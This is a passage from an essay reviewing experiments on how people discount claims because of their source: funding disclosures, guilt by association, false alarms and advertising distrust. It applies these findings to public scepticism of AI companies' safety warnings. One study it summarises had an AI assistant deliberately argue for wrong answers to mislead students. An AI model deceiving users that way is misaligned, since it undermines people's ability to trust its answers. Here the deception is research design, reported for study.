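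The table gives the size of the drop in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a measure on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
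| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The first four drops did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, flaws in the study did not cause a larger drop than a conflict of interest.

That ranking is hard to justify. A study that reports cancer rates without comparing them to anything provides almost no support for a claim about cancer, while a paid consultant's study may still be sound. Likewise, a claim that rests on fabricated data should lose all credibility, but there is a fair chance that a scientist who committed fraud in an earlier paper was honest in this one. People who react equally to both criticisms in each pair are either too hard on the scientist or too easy on the study. They also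 seem strangely indifferent to sloppiness, which is a good reason to doubt a result. Barnes and colleagues thought it unlikely that participants had misunderstood the criticisms of method, because each sentence stated the flaw outright and earlier research had found that even adolescents can spot such flaws.

On the other hand, participants never saw any data. They had only Dr Martinez's word and then a reason to doubt it, and a source's interests matter most in that situation. The drops were also fairly modest. One claim scored 3.03 on its own, on a scale where lower numbers meant more agreement, so a typical drop in agreement of about 0.6 points would move it close to the middle. Participants seem to have ignored the report, as one should with a worthless source, rather than treating it as evidence for the opposite.

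This is more like reading a headline about an AI company's safety test than reading the test report. The best comparisons for reading the report come from medicine.

### Doctors reading trials paid for by drug companies

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, varied the quality of the evidence and its source separately. They wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for diabetes, angina and high cholesterol. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as blinding and how many patients dropped out. The summary either named a drug company as the funder and said that the lead author had financial ties to it, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, as the funder, or did not mention funding. That made 27 versions. Each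 of 269 specialists in internal medicine read three, which together covered every level of rigour and every kind of funding.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs from the more rigorous trials. But they also rated trials lower when a company had funded them. The odds of seeing a company-funded trial as highly rigorous were 0.63 times as high as for a trial that did not mention funding (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.87). The odds of having confidence in its results were 0.71 times as high (0.51 to 0.98), and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high (0.49 to 0.94). If half the doctors would otherwise have been confident in a result, an odds ratio of 0.71 would lower that to about 42%. The gap was wider when company-funded trials were compared with NIH-funded ones.

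Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors had downgraded high-quality and low-quality trials similarly. He and his colleagues argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, and that excessive scepticism could keep good results from reaching patients.

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), posted on the blog of NEJM, the journal that published the study, makes the opposing case that a summary cannot show every decision that might favour the sponsor. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, switch to whichever outcome looks best, or leave its failed trials unpublished, and the published trial can still be large, blinded and randomised. If this is what the doctors feared, they were right to discount the rigorous trials too, because the rigour they could see does not protect against it.

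This is a good defence of their lower confidence, but it works less well for their ratings of rigour. The summaries described the same methods whoever paid for the trial, yet the doctors rated those methods less rigorous when a company did. Perhaps they suspected flaws that the summary left out. Or a bad impression of the sponsor may have spread to everything else about the trial, which would be an error even for someone with good reasons to distrust drug companies.

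Gorski judged that most of the doctors were about right, or perhaps slightly too sceptical. Nobody can settle this by comparing the odds ratios with the Cochrane review's figure for how much more often company-funded trials come out positive. The doctors gave ratings, and there is no agreed way to convert those into probabilities that the drugs worked.

### Two trials in which funding made no clear difference

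Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists. Each read one summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. The summary reported either that the new drug beat an established one, or that it was equally effective but had worse side effects. Half the versions disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that the second author was a consultant for the company. The trial had the same weaknesses in every version, including a follow-up of only four weeks and no blinding.

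The survey had 395 complete responses. On a ten-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the credibility of the company-funded trial 4.64 on average, and the same trial without the disclosure 4.76. The difference of 0.12 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.47). The trial's result mattered much more, as the psychiatrists rated disappointing results 5.10 and favourable ones 4.29. Tijdink and colleagues thought this might be because the psychiatrists knew that journals publish too many successes.

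On average, the psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10. But those who agreed most strongly did not judge the company-funded trial more harshly. Funding also did not affect their judgments more when the result favoured the company, which is the kind of result a sponsor has reason to exaggerate. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may underestimate the influence of funding, which would be the opposite of over-discounting.

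In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took summaries of 75 real company-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions, translated them into French and disguised the authors and drugs. Each of 354 French general practitioners then read one summary, which disclosed either nothing, the funding, or the funding and the authors' financial ties. Average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 out of 10 with no disclosure, 3.8 with the funding disclosed, and 3.2 with both disclosed. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect only a large effect and said they could not rule out a smaller one.

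### Why the results differ

The trial by Kesselheim and colleagues and the two later trials disagree less than they appear to, because all three are compatible with doctors applying a small discount. A standard conversion turns Kesselheim and colleagues' odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence into a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals in both later trials include an effect of that size. The Dutch trial's interval extends to a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation (estimated from the width of the interval). In the French trial, the interval extends to a slightly smaller drop for funding alone and to about half a standard deviation for funding and financial ties together.

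They fit less well with the drops of 0.41 and 0.58 that Barnes and colleagues found for conflicts of interest. One likely reason is that the doctors could judge methods and results, while the students and the online panel saw only a single sentence. Another is that Barnes and colleagues worded the conflict as a criticism of the scientist and placed it directly after the claim, which makes it harder to overlook than a routine funding note at the bottom of a summary.

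The design may also have mattered. Doctors in the American study each saw three trials with different funding, and the contrast may have drawn their attention to the funding, whereas the Dutch and French doctors each saw only one trial. Some of the American doctors may have guessed the study's purpose. NEJM's post says participants knew it was about funding disclosure, but Science-Based Medicine reports that their invitation described a study of prescribing decisions.

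Readers may also assume that a company is behind any trial of a new drug. If so, they learn little from disclosure, and only naming a different funder would change their minds. That would fit the wider gap Kesselheim and colleagues found when they compared company funding with NIH funding, and the French doctors' very low confidence even when they read nothing about money. Neither later trial included a publicly funded version, so they could not have detected this.

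The same could happen with AI. A reader who thinks the industry pays for all AI safety research would already discount a test before being told that a company funded it, so the disclosure would not increase their distrust. An experiment that compared only "company-funded" with "funder not mentioned" would not detect that distrust.

### A university that works with industry

The trials above concerned evidence from a company or its paid authors. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) looked at what happens when a company is one partner among several. In the first of three experiments, 526 American adults read about a planned study of whether low levels of trans fats in food harm health. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations of one to four partners, drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University,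 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (a government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaigning organisation).

Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about the partnership, for example that it would hide important findings that did not suit its members. Across the experiments, one of which concerned genetically modified food, including a company in the partnership clearly lowered how fairly participants expected the partners to conduct the research. This made them less willing to accept the research as a legitimate source of knowledge.

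This is a spillover onto the other partners, but it may be reasonable rather than guilt by association. A food company that helps run a study of its own ingredients may be able to influence what the study reports, so a university that works with it deserves less trust on that subject than one working alone. The participants also had no findings to weigh, because the research had not taken place. They were predicting how the partners would behave, so the experiment cannot show whether the participants would have ignored good evidence.

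An AI company that gives outside researchers early access to a model may be able to set conditions on what they test and publish. A reader who knows of such conditions can reasonably discount the results. The reader has less reason to discount results from researchers who tested the public version without the company's help.

### Distrust that spreads between people

*Guilty by Mere Association* (Walther, 2002) reports five experiments that isolate guilt by association by using links that give the disliked person no influence over the other. When a neutral person appeared together with a disliked one, participants came to like the neutral person less. The dislike also spread to people whom participants already associated with the neutral person, even though these people had never appeared with the disliked one. Liking spread in the same way, and in one experiment the effect was hard to undo.

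This could explain why people turn against a safety researcher who once shared a stage with an AI executive, or even against that researcher's colleagues. But the participants judged whether they liked people, not whether a claim was true, and someone can dislike a researcher and still believe their test results.

Studying how scientists react to fraud comes closer to measuring whether they believe findings. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens examined misconduct cases handled between 1993 and 2008 by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations of federally funded medical research. They followed scientists who had previously worked with the guilty person but had no part in the misconduct. After the scandal, other scientists cited these past collaborators 8–9% less often than a comparison group.

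Hussinger and Pellens interpret this as stigma. They compare it with Hollywood during the Red Scare, where an earlier study found that actors merely associated with a blacklisted person became less likely to get parts. The Office publishes the names of the guilty, so other scientists could have found out who was innocent. Hussinger and Pellens consider it rational to avoid the guilty scientist's own work, but say that ignoring other people's sound work wastes knowledge.

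But they also think individual scientists may be behaving reasonably, because nobody can check every result and reputation is a useful shortcut. Someone who worked closely with a fraud may have been careless about checking data, or may have been involved in something that investigators missed. An 8–9% drop in citations would not be an absurd response to a small chance of either. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief, since a scientist might trust a paper but avoid citing a name that reviewers associate with a scandal.

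For AI research, the finding makes it plausible that distrust of a company extends to people who used to work with it. It gives much weaker support for the idea that distrust extends to someone who merely agrees with the company, because the collaborators had at least worked with the guilty scientist. Even for them, the penalty was only a modest reduction.

### When the source should make no difference at all

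In most of these studies, the source was relevant to whether the claim was true, so it is hard to say that any particular person was wrong to discount the claim because of its source. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking people to judge whether arguments were fallacious, which does not depend on who wrote them.

They showed 505 Americans comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. Four groups saw the same comments labelled as written by a human, an AI system or one of two mixtures of both, and a fifth group saw them without a label. Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

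The labels made no difference to ratings of the sound comments, but participants rated fallacious comments much more favorably when they thought a human was responsible. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance, compared with 2.53 when it named an AI system and 2.40 without a label. Participants who thought a human was responsible also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they were reading less carefully.

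The experiment is clear evidence that the supposed origin of an argument can distort judgements of its quality. But the distortion came from trusting human authors too much. The AI label did not make people harsher than no label, and sound comments did equally well under every label, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that a distrusted label makes people reject good arguments. The ad hominem was also not among the eight fallacies tested, and a comment by an AI system differs from a report by an AI company.

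### Proposals from an opponent

The standard test of reactive devaluation is to attribute the same proposal to different sources and compare how people rate it. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross, Israeli Jews rated a peace proposal lower when they thought it came from the Palestinians than from their own government.

Although the proposal's text was the same, its value to the reader might have depended on who offered it. A deal offered by an opponent probably contains something the opponent wants, and perhaps a drawback the reader has not noticed. The same is true when an AI company proposes rules for its own industry. Critics can reasonably suspect that licensing would shut out smaller rivals, even if they would have missed that problem had a consumer group made the proposal.

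This reasoning does not apply to findings. The effects of a set of rules may depend on who drafts and applies them, but a model's ability to break into a network is the same no matter who reports it. A critic can consistently believe a company's finding and oppose the law the company recommends in response.

### The four questions answered

None of these studies asked people to judge a finding about AI risk, so the answer to the third question is no for every label. The others vary:

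| Label | Shown in experiments? | Shown for scientific or risk findings? | Larger than the warranted discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fallacy | Yes, for comments with different author labels | Perhaps, in doctors' ratings of rigour | Yes for the comments, but as excessive trust in human authors |
| Ad hominem | Yes, for attacks on honesty or motives, but not on competence | Yes among the public, and mixed among doctors | Probably in some cases, since a consulting fee did as much damage as a missing control group |
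| Guilt by association | Yes, for liking and disliking people | Only indirectly, through citations | Unknown |
| Reactive devaluation | Yes, for a peace proposal | No | Unknown |

How useful each study is for the last question depends largely on whether it held the evidence constant. Kesselheim and colleagues, Tijdink and colleagues, and Buffel du Vaure and colleagues held it constant and gave readers methods and results to assess. Together they found that readers discounted the evidence slightly or not at all. Nahar and colleagues also held the comments constant. Barnes and colleagues kept the claim the same but supplied almost no evidence for it, and found the largest effects of a conflict of interest. Besley and colleagues gave people no results to judge. Walther measured attitudes to people. Hussinger and Pellens had to rely on a comparison group because researchers cannot randomly assign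 scientists to a scandal.

The evidence that people reject claims because of their source is therefore strongest when people know little except who is speaking. It is weakest for the case critics of AI scepticism usually have in mind, in which someone sees a sound test result and rejects it anyway. To find out whether this is common, researchers would need to show people the same AI safety test attributed to a company, a university that works with the company, or a university that merely agrees with it, and vary the quality of the test separately.

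## Check for fatigue from past false alarms

People can also distrust a warning because of what the industry has said before. *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea*, an August 2024 column in The Irish Times, said the early warnings about AI were "starting to sound like a weird form of marketing". Its writer recalled a party in San Francisco eighteen months earlier, where a guest had said that AI was about to demolish everyone's way of life. Since then, the writer said, accountants, designers and software engineers had kept their jobs, elections had gone ahead, and customers had recently returned more of the start-up Humane's $699 AI pins than they had bought.

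The columnist complains that warnings had not come true and that products had not lived up to their advertising. Either complaint could lead to hype backlash, and researchers have studied the two separately. Failed warnings may produce a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Misleading advertising may produce *defensive distrust*, in which one deceptive advertisement makes people suspicious of advertising in general. The hype cycle is the least useful explanation, although it sounds like the most obvious one.

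### The hype cycle describes markets

Gartner's hype cycle chart rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls to a "trough of disillusionment" before a partial recovery. Someone who scoffs at AI warnings may seem to be in the trough and likely to take the warnings seriously in time.

The chart may not describe technologies very well. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They kept the idea of hype, but suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop.

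Even if every technology followed the hype cycle, the curve wouldn't show why a market's expectations fell. People may have changed their minds, or the enthusiasts may have stopped talking and the sceptics started. Placing someone in the "trough of disillusionment" also doesn't show whether they are right to be disappointed.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Researchers on warnings usually cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) for the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz studied in the laboratory how people's fear of a threat changes after an earlier threat did not occur. However, people can stop fearing a threat and still believe it is possible. Someone who has sat through many fire drills, for example, may feel no alarm when the bell rings but still think there could be a fire.

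Later experiments measured people's behaviour. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads over a series of nights. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a computerised decision aid's recommendation. If they did not salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Some of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and the researchers varied the frequency of false alarms between groups.

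Groups that received a very high rate of false alarms made worse decisions. Slightly lowering the rate did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. A very low rate also led to worse decisions, probably because an adviser can avoid nearly all false alarms only by not warning people on doubtful nights, some of which turn out icy.

Participants followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing, which is the most useful result for anyone who issues warnings. A mild night doesn't make a 30% forecast of ice wrong, but it may leave people who were flatly told to expect ice feeling misled. Giving a number may not protect Hubinger's credibility in the same way, because nobody can check his 10% chance of extinction against repeated outcomes, as participants could check the forecasts against each night's temperature.

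### False alarms about tornadoes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so these warnings are a good test of whether the laboratory effect occurs when lives are at stake. The National Weather Service calls this proportion the *false-alarm ratio*.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4% to 11%.

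These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people from counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of the severe weather, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, and their odds of acting were about 18% lower for a ratio ten percentage points higher. Trainor and colleagues urged caution because they knew of no earlier study that had linked the ratio directly to behaviour.

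By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether residents said they had acted on a warning. Their data came from four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Trainor and colleagues asked people about a storm they had just been through, while Lim and colleagues relied on longer memories. The later surveys also came after many people had started receiving alerts on their phones. And counties in the south-east may not have differed enough to show an effect. The average false alarm ratio in the later surveys was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in a county where every recent tornado warning had been a false alarm.

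### Actual and perceived false alarms

False alarms should only make people stop believing warnings if people notice them, and the surveys suggest that they mostly don't. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), 65% answered 1 or 2. Most of the areas surveyed had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Respondents in the later surveys estimated their local ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios.

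One reason is that the Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false. People have to judge from what they see, and they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Among Trainor and colleagues' respondents, 41% defined it as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% defined it as a warning that nobody should have issued, and some of them thought forecasters were lying. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

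The perceived false alarm ratio did not predict protective action in Trainor and colleagues' study. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were *more* likely to have acted, and their odds of having done so rose by about 8% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the perceived ratio. This may be because people who take shelter are more likely to notice and remember when the tornado doesn't come.

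Studies disagree even on this. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues, who found that false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning both reduced trust in the Weather Service.

A false alarm can make the same person both more doubtful and more attentive. In the south-eastern surveys, 44% agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of future tornado warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. About 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Respondents were only stating their intentions, but looking for more information is a sensible response to an unreliable alarm. A reader of AI warnings can do the same by asking for the test report.

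### When ignoring a warning is a mistake

A person who responds less after many false alarms is not necessarily biased. If three in four tornado warnings are false, a warning means a 25% chance of a tornado somewhere in the area. If nine in ten are false, the chance is 10%, so people should believe warnings less.

Even when people are right to believe a warning less, they may still need to act on it. Suppose that going to the basement is worth the trouble whenever the chance of a tornado in the area exceeds 5% (an invented figure). Someone who stays upstairs because the chance has dropped from 25% to 10% has then made a mistake, even if their belief about the tornado is exactly right. Similarly, a reader may reasonably think that an AI company's latest warning is probably exaggerated and still think that an outsider should check it before the company releases the model.

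The icy-road experiment can identify mistakes of this kind because the researchers set the penalty and could tell good decisions from bad ones. People's decisions got worse at very high false-alarm rates. The tornado studies show at most that people in some places respond less, and don't show whether they respond too little.

The cry-wolf effect has solid support in laboratory experiments and mixed support outside them. But this research all concerned warnings, which are forecasts. None of it tested whether failed forecasts make people reject a finding about risk, and none of it concerned AI. A poor forecasting record is little reason to doubt evidence of something that has already happened, such as a weather service's photographs of a flattened town.

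### Distrust that spreads from one advertiser to others

The Irish Times column's other complaint was about disappointing products. The best-known experiments on how misleading product claims affect later ones are in Darke and Ritchie's *The Defensive Consumer* (2007). They were interested in advertisements like one that calls a base-model car with only standard features "well equipped".

In a series of studies, people who had encountered a deceptive advertisement reacted more negatively to later advertisements, including those from other companies. The distrust carried over to different regions, kinds of product and types of claim, and it also hurt companies with superior products. Darke and Ritchie propose that being fooled brings to mind a negative stereotype of advertising and marketing in general, so the consumer becomes defensive and treats the next advertiser as another example of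 it. The effect was still present for advertisements people saw 24 hours later, according to *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), a report from Darke's university.

Distrust may not require outright deception. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) found that products that failed to meet expectations also produced distrust, which affected people's views of unrelated products and companies. Similarly, someone who buys a useless AI gadget might then refuse to believe anything an AI company says.

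This is the closest experiments have come to showing spillover from product hype to risk findings, but it still falls short for several reasons.

The later messages in these studies were also advertisements. If distrust spreads through a stereotype of marketing, it should affect a safety report only when the reader sees the report as marketing. A reader who sees it as an embarrassing admission might believe it more readily, as people do when a speaker seems to argue against their own interest. Defensive distrust may therefore explain why calling AI warnings a sales pitch is so effective, because the phrase puts them in a category that people have already learned to distrust.

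Part of the spillover was warranted, because the other advertisers also had something to sell, and a shopper who has just learned that advertisers lie has some reason to be more careful with the next one. That lesson does not apply to a university that tests an AI model, which has no product to sell, unless the industry pays for or influences the work. The results for the superior products suggest that people sometimes took their distrust too far, but if they could not tell which products were superior, they had no reason to make an exception for them.

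A consumer who discovers that an advertisement exaggerated should conclude that the product is worse than advertised. Whether this makes a danger less likely depends on the danger. If AI systems are less capable than the companies claim, that is a reason to doubt that they can break into well-defended networks, although a clip-on pin that works badly is weak evidence about a company's most advanced model. But some dangers arise because systems are not capable enough. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is more dangerous if it is worse than its maker says, so evidence that AI is overhyped is a reason to take that risk more seriously rather than dismiss it.

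Experiments have shown defensive distrust of advertising, and they suggest but do not prove that this distrust can go further than is warranted. They have not shown it for scientific findings or AI risk. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, describes research on distrust as fragmented across disciplines, with consumer psychologists studying deceptive advertising and organisational researchers studying unfairness at work, so it would not be surprising if nobody had extended the advertising experiments to warnings about technology.

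Hype backlash has only indirect support, from these two literatures. A direct experiment would show some people inflated claims about what an AI product can do and others accurate claims, then test whether the first group believed a separate report of danger less. Until someone runs it, we can answer the first question about hype backlash only by saying that experiments have shown something similar, and we don't know the answers to the other three.

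### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

Critics who accuse the AI industry of raising false alarms often mention GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI developed in 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model at first and released it in stages. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, 2026) that OpenAI said the model was too dangerous for general release, eventually distributed it anyway, and "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about what the company was building.

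Olson brought this up in a column about a later Anthropic model that the company had also called too dangerous to release widely. She called the new evidence "unsettling" and did not use GPT-2 to dismiss it. She said it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering without any insight into the model.

Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm depends on what OpenAI was claiming. A prediction that the model would do serious harm if released was wrong if no such harm followed. But if OpenAI meant that the model might do serious harm, and so released it slowly and watched as a precaution, it should usually have expected no serious harm. If a careful company held back every model that had a one in ten chance of causing serious harm, nine in ten of those decisions would look unnecessary afterwards. A single release without serious harm should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of that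 company. Twenty in a row should count against it more, because a company whose estimates were right would have only about a 12% chance of such a run.

If "too dangerous" is a fair summary of OpenAI's position, it is closer to a prediction than a precaution, and people who remember the announcement that way are entitled to count it against the company. They are also using the stricter of the two popular definitions that Trainor and colleagues recorded, in which a false alarm is a warning that nobody should have issued. Someone who thinks OpenAI was right to be careful with an unfamiliar technology can agree that the danger did not materialise and still call the warning justified.

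It is also harder to establish that GPT-2 did no harm than that a tornado never occurred. The Weather Service sends people to look for damage, and counts a warning as a false alarm if nobody can confirm a tornado. Nobody searches for misleading text in a comparable way, and a modest amount of machine-written spam could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's defenders could add that the delay gave others time to prepare, but this deserves little weight without evidence that somebody did, because the same could be said of any warning that came to nothing. The simplest reading is that GPT-2 was much less dangerous than the announcement made it sound.

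That conclusion has limited relevance to other models, because it concerns one announcement by one company about a model far weaker than those of 2026. It is a sensible reason to ask for evidence about the next supposedly dangerous model. But a reader who uses it to reject that evidence is over-discounting, because the harmlessness of GPT-2 is very weak evidence about what a different model did in a test.

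We also can't assume that GPT-2 caused anybody's scepticism. Most people who now know the story probably learned it years later, from an article that presented it as a false alarm. Their sense of how often the industry has been wrong therefore depends on which examples writers chose. Similarly, in the tornado surveys, people's estimates had little to do with the local record. A fair count of the industry's warnings should include those that came true as well as GPT-2.

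### Does repeated error destroy trust?

The talk of AI companies crying wolf assumes that people notice errors and remember them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this assumption with errors made by an AI assistant, though not with warnings. American undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for some students, in half of them for others, and in none for a third group. The researchers wanted to know how often students would switch to the assistant's answer in the fifth.

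In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, those with a reliable assistant switched to its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% for those whose assistant had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, 128 students received no such feedback, and they switched about as often whether the assistant had always been right (90%) or always been wrong (89%).

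A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, students gave in to a previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some students saw only a one-line recommendation instead of a conversation, which is closer to reading a headline. They were much harder to persuade, but again their trust depended on the assistant's record only when they received feedback.

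So repeated errors do erode trust if people find out about them promptly. Trust in the assistants started high and fell as people learned of the errors. This fits the tornado research, where people weren't officially told about false alarms and had little idea how many there had been. It also suggests that warnings about AI should produce less fatigue than critics and companies tend to assume, because the outcomes are slow to emerge and disputed, so few people are ever clearly told that a particular warning was wrong.

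In the first experiment, 61% of the students accepted an assistant's fifth answer after it had been wrong four times in a row, though on questions they felt unsure about. Like the people who took inflated advice about coins in a jar, they seem to have discounted a bad source too little. But the assistant was helping them, and they had no particular reason to dislike it. Someone who already resents AI companies may need less evidence to dismiss them.

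The students were also poor at working out why the assistant was wrong. After the first experiment, those with the unreliable assistant knew it had made many errors. When asked whether it had been mistaken or had deliberately misled them, they rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The assistant had actually been following instructions to mislead them. Anyone looking back on GPT-2 faces the same difficulty, because an honest mistake and a publicity stunt would have left the same record.

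## Check for overreading of motives

Calling an AI warning "marketing" is a guess about why the company issued it. *Motivated cynicism* means assuming bad motives in a source because it is convenient. Applying the term to such guesses implies that people overestimate how far self-interest drives others, and that they do so because it suits them. These claims need separate tests, because someone can overestimate selfishness through an honest mistake, and a convenient suspicion can be correct.

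### Do people overestimate self-interest?

*Startling differences between humans*, from the newsletter Experimental History, describes an example that appears to come from research Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published in 1998. When asked if they would give blood, 63% of participants said they would do it for nothing and 73% said they would for $15, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants guessed that only 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing.

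These participants thought others were only about half as generous as the others claimed to be. However, nobody in the example had to give blood, and some who said they would might not have. In research published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found that people overestimated how generously they would behave and were more accurate about their peers. If that happened here, the guess of 32% may have been closer to the truth than the 63%.

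Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, avoided this problem by asking married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad joint outcomes and to predict how others would divide it. According to PsyBlog, husbands and wives took responsibility for some of the good and some of the bad events in their marriage. A psychology blog at Colby College reports that the video game players expected their teammates to claim more responsibility for what helped them win than for missed shots and lost lives. Participants generally expected others to be more self-serving than those others actually were. Kruger and Gilovich called this *naive cynicism*, which is the best-established name for the first claim.

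The experiments measured something close to what critics suspect of AI companies, which is biasing a judgement in one's own favour. But a husband who claims too much credit for the housework has little to gain, and his wife will correct him. A company announcing the results of its own test may have much more at stake and nobody to contradict it, so people can be too cynical about their spouses and still be right about a company.

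### Guessing what other people work for

The most detailed evidence concerns people's motives at work. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) proposed an *extrinsic incentives bias*, in which people think others care more than they themselves do about external rewards such as pay and job security, and less about internal ones such as learning new things. The paper cites a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school entrance test, in which 64% said they wanted to be lawyers because the law appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought the same of their peers, while 62% thought their peers were motivated by money.

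In Heath's first study, 74 business students at the University of Chicago ranked eight motives for working, four extrinsic and four intrinsic. They then predicted the average rankings of their classmates, of managers at Citibank and of the bank's customer service staff. Heath could check the predictions against rankings from comparable classmates and from the bank's employees. He offered $10 to anyone whose predictions were reasonably accurate.

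The students put an extrinsic motive first for themselves 22% of the time. They predicted that the managers would do so 54% of the time and the customer service staff 85% of the time. On average, they expected pay to be the most important motive for both groups, but both groups ranked it seventh out of eight. The customer service staff put developing their skills first.

About half the students expected to win the $10, but 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else shared their motives, 62% would have won.

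People seem able to make this mistake without wanting to see their own motives as nobler than other people's. In another study, Heath had 47 students rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he adjusted for those ratings. The students seemed to be using a mistaken theory of what motivates people.

Heath also found the bias among people who knew each other, in a survey of 25 managers and 29 customer service staff at Citibank who dealt with each other daily. Managers thought a typical fellow manager cared more about extrinsic rewards than they themselves did, and customer service staff thought the same even about a friend on their team. But the customer service staff did not think their own manager cared more about these rewards than they did. This makes it harder to explain the bias as resentment of people with more power and money.

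A third study suggests how this bias might arise with AI researchers. Students read descriptions of classmates' previous jobs and predicted what would motivate them. They saw a classmate as more driven by extrinsic rewards, such as pay, than themselves only when they disliked the classmate's job. Similarly, a reader who thinks that testing chatbots for signs of rebellion is a silly job may conclude that the testers must do it for the salary.

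Heath compared people's guesses with what others said about themselves, and bank employees may have ranked pay seventh because they did not want to seem greedy. Heath acknowledges that his studies don't prove who was wrong. He argues that the students were asked to predict the employees' answers, so they should have allowed for any tendency to give respectable ones. The students did predict the answers badly, but they may still have been right about how much pay mattered. The studies also took place in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different theories about why others work.

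Ylikoski's *Understanding the norm of self-interest* discusses Miller's idea that people behave selfishly because they think others expect them to. If Miller is right, cynicism about people's motives could become more accurate as more people adopt it.

### Judging a generous act by one's own beliefs

In experiments published in 2011, Clayton Critcher and David Dunning, whose term "attributional cynicism" was discussed earlier, checked whether people's judgements of an act followed from their other beliefs. They could do this without knowing anyone's true motives.

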